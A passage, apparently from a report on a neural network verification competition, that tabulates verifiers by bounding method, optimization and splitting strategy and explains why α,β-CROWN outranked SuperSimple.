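| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds | Tuned slopes, added constraints, MILP for small networks | Splits inputs or neurons, gradient attack |
| Vibecheck | Linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets | Tuned slopes, MILP | Branch and bound |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes | – | Splits inputs or neurons |
| NeuralSAT | Approximate bounds | Linear programs | Splits inputs or neurons, learns clauses |
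| NNV | Star sets, zonotopes | Linear programs | Sampling, splits neurons |
| CORA | Zonotopes | – | Splits inputs and neurons |
| nnenum | Star sets, zonotopes, linear bounds | Linear programs | Splits neurons |
| SuperSimple | Linear bounds | Tuned slopes | Gradient attack |
| SobolBox | – | Local search, particle swarms | Sobol sampling |

Because of duality, linear bounds could also go in the optimization column, so the boundaries between the components are partly a matter of convention. The scheme still helps explain results. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN compute their bounds with the same library and both tune the slopes, but only α,β-CROWN splits the problem and adds constraints. α,β-CROWN came first and SuperSimple ninth. Splitting probably explains much of the difference, though α,β-CROWN also had a graphics processor and many more specialized techniques.

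Closed-loop tools combine components too, and they need a further one for the plant, such as the Taylor models in CROWN-Reach.
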